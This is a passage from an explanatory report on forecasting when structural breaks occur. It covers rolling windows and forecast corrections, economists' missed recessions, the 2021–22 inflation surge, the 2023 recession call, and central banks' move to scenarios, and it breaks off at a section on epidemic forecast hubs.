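Methods that adapt faster to a break are less accurate in calm periods, because they rely on fewer observations and so pick up more noise. Eklund and colleagues measured both the gain after a break and the loss in calm periods. In their simulations, a single shift comes ten periods after forecasting starts, and forecasting continues for another forty. The table shows each method's typical error (root mean squared error) divided by that of the same model fitted to all the data, so a figure below 1 means that the method reduced the error.

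| Repair | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break monitoring, 20-period handover | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 60-period window | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 20-period window | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.58 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Slow down-weighting | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Fast down-weighting | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.58 |

The short window and fast down-weighting improve forecasts equally after the large shift, but when there is no shift, fast down-weighting makes forecasts 25 percent worse and the short window only 9 percent worse. Monitoring is the safest repair but the least useful after a large shift, since it has to detect the break and then wait for enough data. Eklund and colleagues regard averaging over windows as a good compromise. It gives up some of the possible gain but does almost no harm without a shift, and it doesn't require choosing a window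 length.

They also tried the methods on real data. On 94 British economic series, about a third of which contained identifiable breaks, averaging over windows reduced the typical forecast error by an average of 8 percent in one test period and 10 percent in the other. On 97 American series, with far fewer identifiable breaks, the results ranged from 3 percent worse to 5 percent better across three periods. The real data show the same pattern as the simulations, but the average gains are much smaller than those after the largest simulated shift.

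### Correcting the combined forecast

A forecaster can adjust the combined forecast by its latest error instead of changing the members. If last quarter's forecast was 2 points too low, the usual intercept correction adds 2 points to the next one. This treats the latest error as evidence that the average level has changed.

In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) propose adding only part of the latest error to the next combined forecast, with one half as a starting point. They illustrate this with forecasts of 1953 airline passenger miles that Bates and Granger used. The two original forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their average had a mean squared error of 150. From June to December, the average was too high every month. Adding half of the previous month's error reduced the mean squared error to 103, a bigger improvement than averaging had made.

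The cost of such corrections is easy to calculate. Suppose the combined forecast's errors are pure noise with a variance of 1, unrelated from one period to the next, and then a shift of 3 arrives that the members never adapt to. The mean squared errors are:

| Correction | Before the shift | First period after it | Later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Half of the last error | 1.25 | 10.25 | 3.5 |
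| All of the last error | 2 | 11 | 2 |

Before the shift, the full correction doubles the mean squared error because it adds last period's noise to this period's, while the half correction raises it by a quarter. In general, the half correction reduces the mean squared error only if the correlation between successive errors is above 0.25. In the first period after the shift, both corrections make the forecast slightly worse because the last error they can use comes from before the shift.

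Liu and Vasnev tested their correction on a different kind of break, a change in how strongly each forecast's error carries over into the next period. They averaged two forecasts and changed this persistence halfway through 120 periods. When persistence rose in both forecasts, the half correction reduced the mean squared error after the break by 45 percent. When it fell in only one, the reduction was 33 percent. When it fell in both, the correction increased the error by 11 percent.

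They also tried estimating the best fraction from past errors rather than fixing it at one half. After persistence fell in both members, this did more harm, raising the error by 35 percent in the first twelve periods, because the estimate still reflected the earlier, more persistent errors. A correction therefore has the same weakness as adaptive weights if it is estimated from data that a break has made obsolete. It also helps less at longer horizons. On forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Liu and Vasnev found that the gains largely disappeared four quarters ahead.

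### Breaks chosen by the researcher

The ranking of the repairs depends on the kind of break the researcher builds in. In an earlier version of their study, *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (2011), Eklund, Kapetanios and Price derived formulas for a series whose average moves in random jumps that add up over time. The squared error of a forecast equal to the mean of all past data grows in proportion to the length of the record. Averaging over windows cuts that growth by about 61 percent. The error of a rolling window depends on the window's length, not the record's, and exponential down-weighting keeps the error within a fixed limit.

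If each break instead sets a new level at random around the same fixed centre, most of these differences vanish. With long records and long windows, the full-data forecast, the rolling window and the average over windows all do equally well. The simulations in the 2013 version fit this pattern. When breaks came every 20 periods on average and the jumps added up, a 20-period window reduced the typical forecast error by as much as 43 percent. The reduction was at most 6 percent when each break set a new level, though those simulations also used a different forecasting model. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of break to expect can't tell from either result which method will work best.

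Simulated forecasters also have an easier task than real ones. In the test of break monitoring, the forecaster knows there will be at most one break. Ulbricht points out that the possible dates of a break in a real economic series often span several years, even in hindsight, because statisticians revise the data and a single odd figure may be an outlier.

Finally, every repair needs data from after the break. With quarterly data, five new observations take fifteen months to arrive, and even after that wait, fast down-weighting in the invented case would miss more than a third of the jump.

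## Scored records of economists' forecasts in recessions

Real forecasting records can show how often a whole panel misses in the same direction. Recessions provide the largest sample because economists publish monthly growth forecasts for dozens of countries, and official output figures later show how far off those forecasts were.

### 153 recession years

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, scored forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They used consensus forecasts from the firm Consensus Economics, which average private economists' forecasts. The forecasts for each year start in January of the year before and end in December of that year. An and colleagues counted a year as a recession if output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or about 12 percent.

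| Date of forecast | Recessions correctly forecast (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Average error in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | −5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | −4.82 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | −2.01 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | −0.41 |

Errors are in percentage points, and a negative error means the forecast was too high.

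In April of the year before a recession, forecasters predicted average growth of about 3 percent, close to their average forecast for all years. A baseline forecast of ordinary growth would have been about as accurate. Between October of that year and April of the recession year, forecasters cut their forecasts for 147 of the 153 recession years, but not by enough.

The 153 recession years aren't separate tests. Forty of them are from 2009, and six are from Greece, which was in recession from 2008 to 2013. One global shock that every panel misses adds dozens of misses to the count.

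Forecasters also missed booms, which An and colleagues defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Forecasts for boom years started near the average for all years and rose slowly. In December of the boom year, they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low.

### 2008–09 and other periods

Consensus forecasts did worst in the financial crisis. Prakash Loungani's blog, Unassuming Economist (2017), quotes a Wall Street Journal column on his research, which found that the consensus had predicted none of 62 recessions around the world in 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before. Kling's *The Dismal Forecasting Record* quotes a related count for 77 countries. In April 2008 the consensus predicted no recession in any of the 49 countries that had one in 2009. By September 2009 it predicted 54 recessions, five more than occurred.

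Forecasters' record in recessions is much the same with or without 2009, a deep recession tied to a financial crisis. A critic writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, complained that 2009 was being used as the definitive illustration of forecasters' failings, but An and colleagues found that the consensus at the longest horizon missed all 70 recession years before 2008 and 78 of the 83 from 2008 on. The five it predicted that far ahead probably came after 2009, when some countries were already in long slumps.

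An earlier post on Loungani's blog, Unassuming Economist (2012), reports that private forecasters predicted only two of 60 recessions in the 1990s a year ahead. Of the 26 recessions in the G7 and seven large emerging economies in the 2000s, forecasters predicted two a year ahead, eight by February of the recession year and 16 by August. They still hadn't recognized six of them when the year ended.

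### The forecaster's dilemma

All these counts select years that turned out badly, which can make a good forecaster look bad. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate this with a simulation in which only a third of the variance in outcomes is predictable. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. An "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5 to the forecast. A third forecaster always predicts the long-run average. These are their mean squared errors:

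| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. If the press and the public look at forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

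The perfect forecaster also looks biased on the extreme cases. When the outcome is 3 above average, the perfect forecast is only 1 above average, because nobody could have foreseen the rest. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the same point about any evaluation that sorts forecasts by what happened later.

BNP Paribas examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters since 1968 and found that, for periods when the United States was in recession, 70 percent of growth forecasts for the next quarter and 89 percent of those for four quarters ahead were too optimistic. Even the best possible forecasts would mostly be too optimistic in a sample made up only of recessions, so neither these percentages nor the average error of −5.85 points in An and colleagues' study shows that forecasters made avoidable mistakes.

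Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, and the false-alarm figures make this possible. In April of the year before the forecast year, the consensus was for falling output in 13 cases, and output fell in five of them. When the consensus was for growth, a recession followed in 148 of 1,293 cases, or 11.4 percent. The rate across all cases was 11.7 percent, so a growth forecast gave almost no information about whether a recession was coming. By October of the forecast year, only 3 percent of growth forecasts were for years with a recession, and 78 percent of recession forecasts were right.

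Looking only at bad years therefore doesn't explain the lack of warning at long horizons. Always predicting a recession would have produced 1,153 false alarms. The consensus produced very few in this sample, although many American forecasters later predicted a recession for 2023 that didn't come.

A growth forecast can be positive even when the forecaster sees a serious risk of recession. Someone who sees a 40 percent chance of −2 percent growth and a 60 percent chance of 3 percent growth should report a mean of 1 percent, which counts as a miss if the recession comes.

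Probability forecasts avoid this problem. Members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters estimate the chance that output will fall in each of several quarters. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) scores their estimates from late 1968 to 2019, covering both good and bad quarters. Four quarters ahead, the average probability had virtually no ability to distinguish quarters in which output fell from the others.

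The study also compares the average forecast with those of one member, forecaster #65, who answered more often than all but one of the others. The average was more accurate at every horizon. One member is a small sample, but the choice didn't depend on hindsight about who had been right. The economics writer Tim Harford, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, notes that the media celebrate maverick forecasters when they are right, but that their overall record may be no better than the consensus.

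Lerch and colleagues also recommend scores that emphasize extreme outcomes but still count every occasion. For recessions, such a score would be based on the probabilities each forecaster gave every year to falls in output of various sizes, so a permanent pessimist would be penalized in good years. In their simulation, one of these scores (lower is better) is 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist, which puts the perfect forecaster back ahead.

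### Why forecasts change too late

An and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why forecasters miss recessions, but don't claim to know the cause. The simplest is that the necessary information isn't available. In a review of its own forecasts, the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts for the US Congress, points out that shocks such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the pandemic in 2020 were unforeseeable (CBO, 2023). It also says that economists often can't tell whether a recession has begun until well afterwards. For example, an American recession began in December 2007, but in September 2008 the consensus forecast for 2008 was still growth of about 1¾ percent, according to *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* (Loungani and Tamirisa, 2009).

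Financial crises make the errors larger but don't account for the overall pattern. Loungani and Tamirisa found that in advanced economies, growth fell short of the forecast by an average of 3.0 percentage points in recessions a year after a banking crisis, compared with 1.3 points in all recessions. But their sample contained only five such banking crises. When An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed currency or debt crises, they found that forecasters still revised their forecasts too late, in much the same way.

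Forecasters may also miss recessions because their models pull growth back towards its usual rate. Loungani and Tamirisa found that forecasts made a year ahead cluster around the average growth rate. Fortune (2025) reports that the CBO doesn't forecast recessions and that its estimates generally return to an expected average. Such forecasts will miss booms as well as recessions, as the consensus did, but should do better in recoveries, when growth is returning to normal. For forecasts made at the start of the year in 26 industrialized countries, the San Francisco Fed (2002) cites an average error of about 0.3 points in recovery years and almost 2 points in recession years.

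Forecasters may also react too slowly to news they already have. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test for this in 1987. If a forecaster uses all the available information, nobody should be able to predict the next revision from the last one. If a cut to the forecast in April makes another cut in October likely, the forecaster should have cut the forecast further in April.

An and colleagues applied the test to revisions to forecasts for the same year. When the consensus forecast fell by 1 point between October of the year before and April, it tended to fall by another 0.35 points by the following October. After a fall of the same size, IMF forecasts tended to fall by another 0.21 points.

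Forecasts for recession years fell by about 2.8 points on average between October and April. By a rough calculation, applying the coefficient of 0.35 would have lowered the April forecasts by nearly another point and removed almost half of their remaining error of 2.01. It could not have reduced the error of 5.85 a year earlier by much, because forecasters had hardly begun to revise.

An and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of slow revision in recession years alone. But their test estimates the average cut in those years separately, at about 1.6 points after April, and then checks only whether countries with larger cuts before April also had larger cuts afterwards. The test can't distinguish whether this average cut reflects fresh bad news or a delayed response to old news. Loungani and Tamirisa, using data up to 2008, did find that forecasters smoothed their revisions in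 most recession episodes. Loungani and Rodriguez (2008), in *Economic Forecasts*, also found very smooth revisions for 14 major economies.

The average forecast can change slowly even if no individual economist is slow to revise. Suppose news arrives that should lower every growth forecast by 4 points, but half the panel learns of it this month and half next month. Each economist revises once, by the full amount, but the mean falls by only 2 points each month. Liu and Vasnev cite research in which individual forecasters typically overreacted to news while the consensus underreacted. A user who watches only the mean could therefore see the change later than some panel members do.

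Concern for reputation may also discourage economists from predicting a recession alone and encourage herding. *Why economic forecasting has always been a flawed science*, on Loungani's blog, quotes him as telling a BBC programme that economists gain little from predicting a recession that others miss and lose more if they are wrong.

A fear of wrongly predicting a recession wouldn't explain the missed booms, so An and colleagues think economists lacked information more than incentives. This argument is weaker if economists fear standing out in either direction. Still, the probability forecasts contained almost no information about recessions four quarters ahead, so poor information seems to best explain most of the early miss. Slow revision matters more once the recession year has begun.

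### Agreement with the IMF

The International Monetary Fund's record is almost identical to the private forecasters'. In April of the year before each recession, it missed 147 of the 153 recessions in An and colleagues' study, with the same average error of −5.85 points. In October of the recession year, it still missed 40, compared with 35 for the consensus. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports another researcher's finding that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

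The correlation between the errors in the IMF's and private economists' growth forecasts exceeded 0.9 over all years, not only recessions. By the formula for the effective number of independent members, two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones, so when both groups forecast growth, the second forecast adds almost no reassurance.

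Loungani's 2012 post suggests that private and official forecasters use each other's work and that in many countries both rely heavily on government forecasts. Forecasters can also share assumptions. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank of England's forecasts and those of outside forecasters were about equally accurate, except for inflation four quarters ahead. It notes that both may have relied on financial markets' expectations of interest rates. If they did, an error in those expectations would affect both sets of forecasts.

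The private consensus tended to be slightly more accurate than the IMF. In October of the year before, its forecasts were more accurate in 47 of 63 countries, though the difference was statistically significant in only 14. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that the IMF's forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high, and that in up to half of countries they were less accurate than a naive forecast of average growth.

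### American forecasts through the pandemic

CBO's review, which includes data through the end of 2022, compares CBO's forecasts with those of the presidential administration and the Blue Chip consensus, the average of about 50 private forecasts. For average growth over two years, the typical error from 1980 to 2021 was 1.3 percentage points for both CBO and Blue Chip and 1.5 for the administration. For unemployment, it was 1.0 for all three.

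All three made larger errors on most variables in forecasts issued near the start of recessions, including the one in 2020. They also tended to make their large overestimates at the same times. Blue Chip's average of 50 private forecasts had no advantage over a single government office's forecast at those times.

More recent scoring largely leaves out the break. *LGB+* (2026) compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters with statistical and machine-learning models up to early 2025. Its post-Covid scores start in 2021 for inflation but in 2022 for output and unemployment, because the swings just after the pandemic would distort them. It describes this period as harder to forecast and says that survey forecasters' judgment and up-to-date information give them an edge over purely statistical methods when policy shifts change the regime. This favours human panels, but the scores measure how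 well forecasters adapted after the pandemic struck rather than how large their first miss was.

### Recessions and lasting shifts

Most recessions are turning points rather than regime changes, so these records are good evidence that forecasters share errors but only indirect evidence of how they cope with a lasting shift.

CBO also describes three changes that do fit the definition of a location shift. American labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by 2.8 percent a year in the 25 years before 1974, and then by about 1.5 percent a year until the mid-1990s. It grew by more than 3 percent a year for nearly a decade from 1997, and by 1.4 percent a year from 2006 to 2022. Most forecasters in the 1970s expected the old trend to continue, so their growth forecasts for the second half of the decade were too high. After the 1997 shift, growth forecasts were too low for several years.

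These shifts are much smaller than the forecast error in a typical recession year, but they last longer. The 1974 slowdown cut annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points, which after five years left output per hour about 6 percent below the old trend. That cut was no larger than CBO's typical error in forecasting growth over two years, so a forecaster would have struggled to distinguish it from a normal miss. CBO says the causes of such shifts are easy to identify only several years later.

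Long-run averages can hide these errors. CBO's two-year growth forecasts have an average error close to zero, but they tended to be too low in the 1980s and 1990s and too high after 2000.

Interest rates fell for decades, and the errors in forecasting them did not cancel out. Blue Chip's five-year forecasts of the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, made between 1983 and 2018, were too high by 1.3 percentage points on average, with a typical error of 1.7 points. The squared bias therefore accounts for almost 60 percent of the mean squared error. The administration's forecasts had a smaller bias, 0.8 points, but their typical error was still 1.6 points because their errors varied more.

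## Case studies of the 2021–22 inflation surge and the 2023 recession forecast

Two recent episodes show more about how forecasters come to share a mistake than scored records do, because economists have since re-examined the forecasts and their assumptions. In early 2021 nearly every forecaster expected American inflation to stay low, but it rose to its highest level in four decades. In late 2022 most expected a recession within a year, but the economy kept growing. Both cases are well known because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such failures happen. The recession counts in the previous section are better evidence of that.

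### American inflation in 2021

Thirty-six economists answered the Survey of Professional Forecasters in May 2021. Their median forecast for core PCE inflation, the rise in consumer prices excluding food and energy, was 2.3 percent over the year to the fourth quarter. Early official figures put the outcome at about 4.6 percent, twice the forecast.

The survey also asked for probabilities, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Faster Pace of Economic Rebound with Stronger Labor Markets* (2021) gives the panel's averages:

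| Core PCE inflation in 2021 | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Below 1 percent | 2.4% |
| 1.0 to 1.9 percent | 31.2% |
| 2.0 to 2.9 percent | 56.0% |
| 3.0 to 3.9 percent | 9.9% |
| 4 percent or more | 0.5% |

The panel gave the top range a probability of 0.48 percent, which rounds to the 0.5 percent that the economist Jason Furman later reported. It thought inflation below 2 percent was about three times as likely as inflation of 3 percent or more. No member can have thought the outcome likely, because even if one of the 36 accounted for all the probability in the top range, that person gave it only about a 17 percent chance. For 2022, the panel gave core inflation of 4 percent or more a probability of just 0.18 percent, and core inflation exceeded 4 percent again.

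The longer forecasts were also too low. Twenty-nine members forecast average PCE inflation, including food and energy, for 2021 to 2025, and their answers ranged from 1.9 to 3.2 percent a year. Reis (2026), in *Why did inflation rise and fall in 2021-24?*, finds that from the start of 2021 to the end of 2024, American prices rose 10 percentage points more than the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target implied. Even with no inflation in 2025, the five-year average would be about 3.4 percent a year, above the highest forecast.

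A "no change" baseline did no better than the panel on core inflation, because the first-quarter annual rate of 2.3 percent was the same as the panel's forecast. For the consumer price index, which includes food and energy, the baseline would have given 3.7 percent, and the panel forecast 3.0 percent. The actual rate was about 6.7 percent.

The Federal Reserve made much the same mistake. In March 2021, its policymakers' median projection for core inflation that year was 2.2 percent. They raised it to 3.0 percent in June, 3.7 percent in September and 4.4 percent in December. Each time, their median projection for 2022 stayed below 3 percent.

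Investors also expected the surge to be temporary. Reis shows that expected inflation over the next ten years rose well above expected inflation for the last five of those years, so investors thought most of the extra inflation would come in the first five.

Households did better at anticipating the surge. Their one-year inflation expectations in the University of Michigan's survey looked unusually high from the start of 2021, while industrial production and long-term interest rates gave no such signal and the unemployment rate pointed towards low inflation. But household expectations led actual inflation by only one to three months, and Reis singled them out in hindsight. A few economists also dissented, including Lawrence Summers and Olivier Blanchard, who warned in February 2021 that the government's planned stimulus could overheat the economy.

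### The IMF's errors

*How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (Koch and Noureldin, 2023) examines the IMF's inflation forecasts for 75 economies. Before the pandemic, the bias in forecasts for just one quarter ahead was close to zero. From early 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, these forecasts were too low by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The bias grew until early 2022, even though the IMF kept raising its forecasts, and then began to shrink.

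They also ran a version of Nordhaus's test, which checks whether a forecaster's revisions predict its later errors. In 21 of 54 economies, when the IMF raised a forecast, the outcome tended to be higher still, which suggests that the IMF had revised too little. Forecast errors during the surge were larger in economies where this pattern was stronger.

But the test covers 2011 to 2022, and many of its largest revisions and errors come from the surge, so its result may reflect one run of bad surprises more than a lasting tendency to revise slowly. The *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter on forecasting under structural change, describes a study that supports this caution. Joshua Stillwagon examined American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2016 and found that the consensus revised too slowly only after 1999.

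Koch and Noureldin then compared countries to see what went with larger errors in forecasts of core inflation for 2021. They name four factors:

- **A stronger recovery.** Economies making up about 80 percent of world output turned out to be closer to full capacity in 2021 than the IMF had estimated that January. For each point by which growth beat the forecast, core inflation beat its forecast by another 0.4 points. The IMF's estimate of the usual relationship before the pandemic was 0.15.
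- **Demand pressure on supply chains.** Errors were larger where delivery delays came mainly from a surge in orders, and smaller where they came mainly from disrupted supply.
- **A shift from services to goods.** People who couldn't travel or eat out bought goods instead, and errors were larger where goods prices sped up most relative to services.
- **Tight labour markets.** Errors were larger where job vacancies rose most relative to the number of unemployed people.

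These are correlations that Koch and Noureldin found after the event, some in small samples, such as the comparison of goods and services, which covers only 17 countries. The first factor also leaves a good deal unexplained, since their fitted line implies that core inflation would have exceeded the forecast by about 0.6 points even in a country whose growth was as expected.

Governments had announced the size of their pandemic stimulus by the end of 2020, so forecasters could have used this information at the time. Among advanced economies, extra stimulus worth 10 percent of output was associated with an inflation forecast error about 0.7 percentage points larger. But this association disappears without Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States.

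Stimulus didn't predict errors in growth forecasts, so Koch and Noureldin think forecasters misjudged the limits on supply more than the boost to demand. The American panel's forecasts fit this explanation. The panel forecast growth of 6.3 percent for 2021, and the first official estimate was 5.7 percent. It expected a boom but didn't foresee the effect on prices.

### Assumptions the models shared

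Most of the forecasts assumed that inflation would soon return to about 2 percent. The American panel's forecasts for core inflation fell from 2.5 percent in the second quarter of 2021 to 2.0 percent in the fourth and then stayed there. In *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, Steil and Schuster (2026) show that Federal Reserve policymakers' median projections for two and three years ahead are almost always very close to 2 percent. They argue that such projections state where policymakers want inflation to go. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, also kept predicting a return to 2 percent as inflation climbed in 2021 and 2022, according to an official evaluation summarized in the *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*.

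The reverting model in the theory section behaves this way after a location shift. The assumption that inflation would return to its usual level had worked for two decades, while central banks kept inflation near their targets. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank relied too much on the public continuing to believe that inflation would stay low. A statistical model can include the same assumption without anyone stating it. NIESR's *Why Did US Inflation Forecasts Fail?* (2023) argues against including a constant term in models of inflation. In a simple model that predicts inflation from its own past, a constant usually pulls forecasts back towards a fixed average.

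Many models also assumed that firms would change prices at their usual pace. In the Riksbank's main model, the frequency of price changes was fixed, and a fall in the currency always raised prices by the same proportion of that fall. The evaluation cites research that put this effect at 17.4 percent of the currency movement when inflation was high and 6.9 percent when it was low. Rahbari (2024), in *Why have inflation forecasts been so wrong?*, reports that American firms updated prices twice as often in the second halves of 2021 and 2022 as before the pandemic. A model fitted to calmer years would have understated how fast large cost increases reached consumers.

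Forecasters also shared outside inputs. The Bank of England bases its path for future energy prices on financial market prices, which didn't factor in the jump after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, says that energy prices and other global factors explain much of the Bank's largest error, which was in its August 2021 forecast for the end of 2022. Any forecaster who used the same market prices would have shared the part of the error due to energy prices.

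Because they had so much in common, separate institutions produced nearly the same forecast. Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* notes that in late 2021 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 3.4 percent for the end of 2022, and the European Central Bank forecast 3.2 percent for the euro area. It gives the outcome as 9.2 percent for both, although British inflation was above 10 percent on the index the Bank forecasts. The small gap between the two forecasts was no guide to the size of their errors.

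The war explains only part of the surge, because American inflation had already reached twice the panel's forecast before the invasion. Koch and Noureldin also found that the IMF's 2021 errors were large even excluding food and energy prices.

### Bigger errors and bigger changes

Buiter and Rahbari (2024) argue that inflation forecasting has not obviously become worse. They cite the IMF's finding that errors were 2.5 times as large in 2021 as in 2010–19, and five times as large in 2022. But the year-to-year change in inflation was 2.6 times as large as usual in 2021 and 7.1 times as large in 2022. Errors therefore grew no faster than the changes in inflation that forecasters were trying to predict.

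The comparison is fair because the change in inflation equals the error of a forecast that inflation will stay the same. By these figures, forecasters did about as well as usual against that baseline in 2021 and about 30 percent better than usual in 2022. The 2022 figure is less reliable because Koch and Noureldin didn't yet have full-year outcomes, so they measured how far the IMF revised its forecasts between January and October.

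Even if the argument is right, it supports only the forecasts' accuracy relative to the size of the change. A forecaster who always misses 60 percent of any change in inflation is off by 0.3 percentage points when inflation moves by half a point and by 3 points when it moves by 5, with no change in skill. Rahbari concedes much of this, noting that forecasts don't particularly matter when the variable being forecast hardly changes.

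The argument also barely covers how quickly forecasters learned. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) accept that unpredictable shocks caused some of the Bank's errors, but find that its slow reactions also contributed. The Bank's one-step-ahead errors kept the same sign and grew, and they show that a forecaster could have used a run of errors like this to estimate the new trend. This correction is robust to breaks, though its designers already knew that the trend had broken. The size of the shocks seems a good excuse for the first misses, but a weaker one for errors that continued in the same direction for more than a year.

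Economists also disagree about whether central banks forecast less accurately than private forecasters. Buiter and Rahbari think central banks' inflation forecasts are no worse and may be slightly better, while Steil and Schuster say the Federal Reserve's are systematically less accurate. The difference hardly mattered in 2021, because that spring the Federal Reserve's median inflation forecast was 2.2 percent and the private panel's was 2.3 percent.

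### The recession forecast for 2023

By late 2022 forecasters had become pessimistic, as the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the fastest pace in decades to bring inflation down. In October, economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of a recession within twelve months at 63 percent on average, and they expected output to shrink slightly in the first half of 2023. A Bloomberg Economics model estimated the chance at 100 percent. In December the median Federal Reserve policymaker projected growth of only 0.5 percent over 2023 and unemployment of 4.6 percent at the end of the year.

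No recession occurred in 2023. Output grew by about 3.1 percent over the year, according to the first official estimate, and unemployment stayed below 4 percent throughout. The policymakers' median growth projection was 2.6 points too low, a slightly larger error than the private panel made on core inflation in 2021.

Many forecasters relied on the same few warning signs, so their forecasts were far from independent. The best known was the yield curve, which compares interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. Long-term rates had fallen below short-term rates before every American recession since the late 1960s, and they did so again in 2022. The Conference Board's index of leading indicators, which includes the yield curve, was also falling month after month. Forecasters also had the precedent of the early 1980s, when sharp rate increases brought down inflation but caused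 a deep recession.

Economists have since offered several explanations for why the predicted recession didn't arrive. Many households had savings left from the pandemic. Many had also refinanced their mortgages at low fixed rates, so higher interest rates took longer to reduce their spending. Rahbari lists this refinancing among the important changes in the American economy. Supply also recovered as workers returned, immigration rose and supply chains cleared, so inflation could fall without a slump in demand. The yield curve may have inverted because investors expected interest rates to fall as inflation faded, and not because they expected the economy to shrink. These explanations are compatible, and a single episode can't show how much each contributed.

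Forecasters were slow to recognize the fall in inflation, as they had been with its rise. In June 2023, Federal Reserve policymakers projected year-end core inflation of 3.6 to 4.5 percent, with a median of 3.9 percent. Buiter and Rahbari give the outcome as 3.2 percent, so every projection was too high, even though only half the year remained.

The two episodes also show how hard it is to choose a better forecaster in advance. Summers had been right about inflation in 2021, so someone looking to beat the consensus might well have picked him. In June 2022 he said controlling inflation would take about five years of unemployment at 6 percent or one year at 10 percent. Inflation fell most of the way back to target with unemployment around 4 percent.

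Judged by the probabilities given, the survey's recession forecast was a much smaller failure than the inflation forecast. Economists who give a 63 percent chance should be wrong more than a third of the time, so one miss is weak evidence against them. A logarithmic score penalizes a forecast more the less probability it gave to what happened. The recession forecast's penalty is about 1.0, while the penalty for giving inflation of 4 percent or more a 0.48 percent chance is about 5.3. The press often reported the survey's 63 percent as a plain prediction of recession, which hid this difference. Bloomberg's 100 percent forecast can't be defended in the same way, because it left no room for error.

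### From a central projection to scenarios

The Bank of England responded to its errors by commissioning an outside review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The review, published in April 2024, contained twelve recommendations, and the Bank committed to acting on all of them (Bank of England, 2024). The recommendations covered the Bank's data systems and models, how it learns from past errors, and how it explains uncertainty to the public.

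According to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations* (2024), Bernanke warned in his review that updating the forecast in small steps each quarter may slow the recognition of bigger structural changes. Taylor explains that the Bank built each forecast on the previous one and added only the news since then, so old assumptions stayed in place and distortions could build up.

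Bernanke also recommended that the Bank give less prominence to its central forecast, drop its fan charts and publish more scenarios. A fan chart surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands that show how likely other outcomes are. A scenario is a projection of what would happen under stated assumptions that may not hold, such as a long rise in oil prices.

Other central banks have also turned to scenarios. Central Banking reports that the Bank of Canada suspended its headline forecast after the American tariffs of April 2025 and published scenarios instead. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that central banks increasingly use scenarios alongside fan charts.

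The Bank of England went furthest in April 2026, when its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave three scenarios and no central projection. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 percent in two of the scenarios and at more than 6 percent in the third. Two months earlier, the Bank had expected inflation to fall to about 2 percent that spring, but conflict in the Middle East had since pushed up energy prices. The only recent precedent was May 2020, when the Bank replaced its central projection with a single illustrative scenario.

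Scenarios make it harder to mistake one number for a safe prediction, and they prompt policymakers to consider cases that an average would hide. Taylor doubts that they can replace a central forecast. Scenarios have no probabilities unless someone assigns them, and forecasters build them by changing some assumptions of the central forecast and keeping the rest. If the central forecast is wrong, the scenarios are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

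Inflation in June was 2.6 percent, below all three of the April scenarios. The Bank's short-term projection, which matched the two milder scenarios, had put it at about 3.0 percent, and the third scenario implied a higher figure. In July the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) brought back a central projection, with a milder and an adverse scenario beside it. The Bank said that the three did not cover the full range of risks, and that inflation was more likely to be above the central projection than below it.

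## Deployed multi-model forecasts of epidemics

Epidemic forecasts leave a much denser record than economic ones. Since 2020, modelling teams have issued weekly forecasts with stated ranges for every American state and most European countries, and each outcome was known within about a month. The record covers both several regime changes, including new variants of the Covid-19 virus, and more ordinary influenza waves.

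### How a forecast hub works

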